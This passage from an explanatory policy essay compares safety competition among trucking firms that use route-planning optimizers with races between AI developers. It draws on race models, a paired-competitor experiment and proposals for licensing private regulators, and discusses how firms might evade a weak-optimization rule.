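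The rise in unsafe driving violations is better established than the rise in crashes. Freight boomed in 2018, and if small carriers drove more miles, they would have had more crashes without driving any worse. The eight very large carriers used for comparison are also an imperfect match for one-truck businesses. The data end nine months after the mandate began, so they cannot show whether drivers and customers later agreed on more realistic schedules. Some earlier studies found fewer crashes at carriers with more of these devices, but those carriers had mostly installed them by choice.

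### Models of a race between AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe safety among AI companies as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that all of them develop AI carefully, but none wants to fall behind by being careful alone. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
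- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- A company gains little by breaking ranks.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trucking companies that use route planners meet few of these conditions, since thousands of them compete and most of the harm falls on other people. In the market of 24 firms, a company that was cautious alone lost most of its profit, but it lost very little when all the others were cautious too. Firms in such an industry are therefore unlikely to cooperate voluntarily, although a binding rule would cost them little.

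Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they accept that this may be false because later entrants can learn from a pioneer's mistakes. The assumption is even weaker for a trucking company, because caution mainly leaves it with a slightly worse plan every day and it has no end goal to reach before its rivals.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when computing becomes more expensive for every developer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

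performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly more computing improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax, the paper's term for the alignment tax.

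If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a higher price makes identical developers halve all their computing. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise from 9:1 to 10.7:1, or from a 90% chance to 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, they fall to 7.6:1, or 88.3%. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which means that added performance creates more risk than added safety work offsets.

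They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by making the race closer.

These results assume a contest with one winner, in which all competitors know each other's positions and none can enter or leave. Truckload carriers share a market, and they often enter and leave it. The model still helps distinguish two kinds of cost increase that affect every company. A safety rule sets a minimum level of care, while a higher input price leaves companies free to cut back on care. Stamolampros found that airline safety gets worse when fuel prices rise, which shows that higher input prices can do harm.

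### An experiment with paired competitors

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

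The results did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60%, and a separate test of the players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. After both players had chosen safe development, a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing unsafe development next, compared with a player who was level. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. The estimates also imply that the effect reverses for a player who has just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, so that being further ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play.

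The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. This offers some support for a common rule, because people who respond to a rival's recklessness may hold back if they can rely on the rival to do so too. But the experiment did not test any rule, and its players were individuals who risked only their own payoffs, whereas a company's planner can endanger other people. The results are therefore better evidence of how competitors react to each other than of how a company would set its planner.

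### Limits of a common rule for optimizers

A rule on weak optimization would be harder to enforce than a limit on driving hours. Suppose the law required every planner to choose from the best 10% of human plans, as a 0.1-quantilizer does. A company could run its quantilizer ten times each morning and keep the cheapest result. Each run would obey the rule, but a harmful plan could be up to 100 times as likely as under human planning, rather than up to 10 times with a single run. The company could also train the planner on its most aggressive dispatchers and call their plans the trusted distribution. To detect these tactics, an inspector would need the training data and a record of every run, including discarded plans.

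Regulators could limit things they can see, such as the number of stops on a route. Those limits would be easier to check, but they would cover only harms that someone has already noticed, while weak optimization is meant to guard against harms that no one has noticed yet. A limit on one quantity can also push drivers towards another danger, as happened with electronic logging.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the rule. The example company with $1 billion of revenue saves $6.8 million a year by using a hard optimizer instead of choosing from the best 10% of plans. If the fine is $20 million, the yearly chance of detection must exceed 34% to make cheating unprofitable. If the fine is $100 million, a chance of about 7% is enough, but the fine is then more than twice the company's annual profit, and the company might go bankrupt before paying it.

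*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes a system in which the government licenses private regulators to inspect AI companies, and the companies can see how much effort their regulator makes. Strict inspection changes the companies' behaviour only if it raises the chance of detection enough. Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they find is a poor incentive, because a regulator that deters every violation earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government therefore still needs its own experts, who can discover what the regulators missed.

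A rule also loses much of its advantage if it covers only some competitors. Suppose the law makes 12 of the market's 24 firms use the cautious setting, which saves 50 cents a unit, while the other 12, which are foreign, use the full setting, which saves a dollar.

| Who must be cautious | Profit of a cautious firm | Profit of an unrestricted firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | $1.08 |
| Half the firms | $0.61 | $1.64 |
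| All the firms | $1.04 | none |

Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate AI too little in order to outcompete their rivals. The risk is greater with AI developers, who can sell software across borders, than with local delivery companies, because a government can apply its rules to every truck on its roads, wherever the owner is based. Airlines are in between, since a passenger flying from Europe to Asia can often choose a carrier from a third country.

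Customers may also leave the industry. If a safety rule makes trucking more expensive, some freight will move to railways or to companies' own fleets. A costly aviation rule with a small safety benefit can increase total deaths, because some travellers will drive instead of taking a short flight, and driving is much more dangerous per mile. A factory that installs its own generator may pay less towards the grid's reserves while still relying on the grid when the generator fails.

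A safety rule that applies to every firm can still put small ones at a disadvantage when part of its cost is fixed. Suppose a yearly audit of planning software costs $30,000. That is less than 0.1% of profit for the company with $1 billion of revenue, but more than twice the profit of the carrier with 20 trucks that earned $14,000 in 2025. The small carrier can't recover all of this through higher rates, because larger competitors can cover the audit with a much smaller increase. Its profit therefore falls, and Rose's results suggest that lower profits harm safety most at small firms.

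An exemption for small carriers would cover some of the most dangerous ones. GAO found that the smallest carriers in its sample had an accident rate 20% above that of the whole group. Exemptions also encourage firms to avoid the rule. Trucks with engines from before 2000 do not need electronic logs, and Scott and colleagues suggest investigating whether some firms keep old trucks for that reason.

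Regulators could instead inspect the companies that sell planning software. One inspection would cover thousands of small carriers, which could share its cost through the price of the software. This would work only if customers could not change the cautious setting or get around it by running the planner repeatedly. Large companies that write their own planners would need separate inspections.
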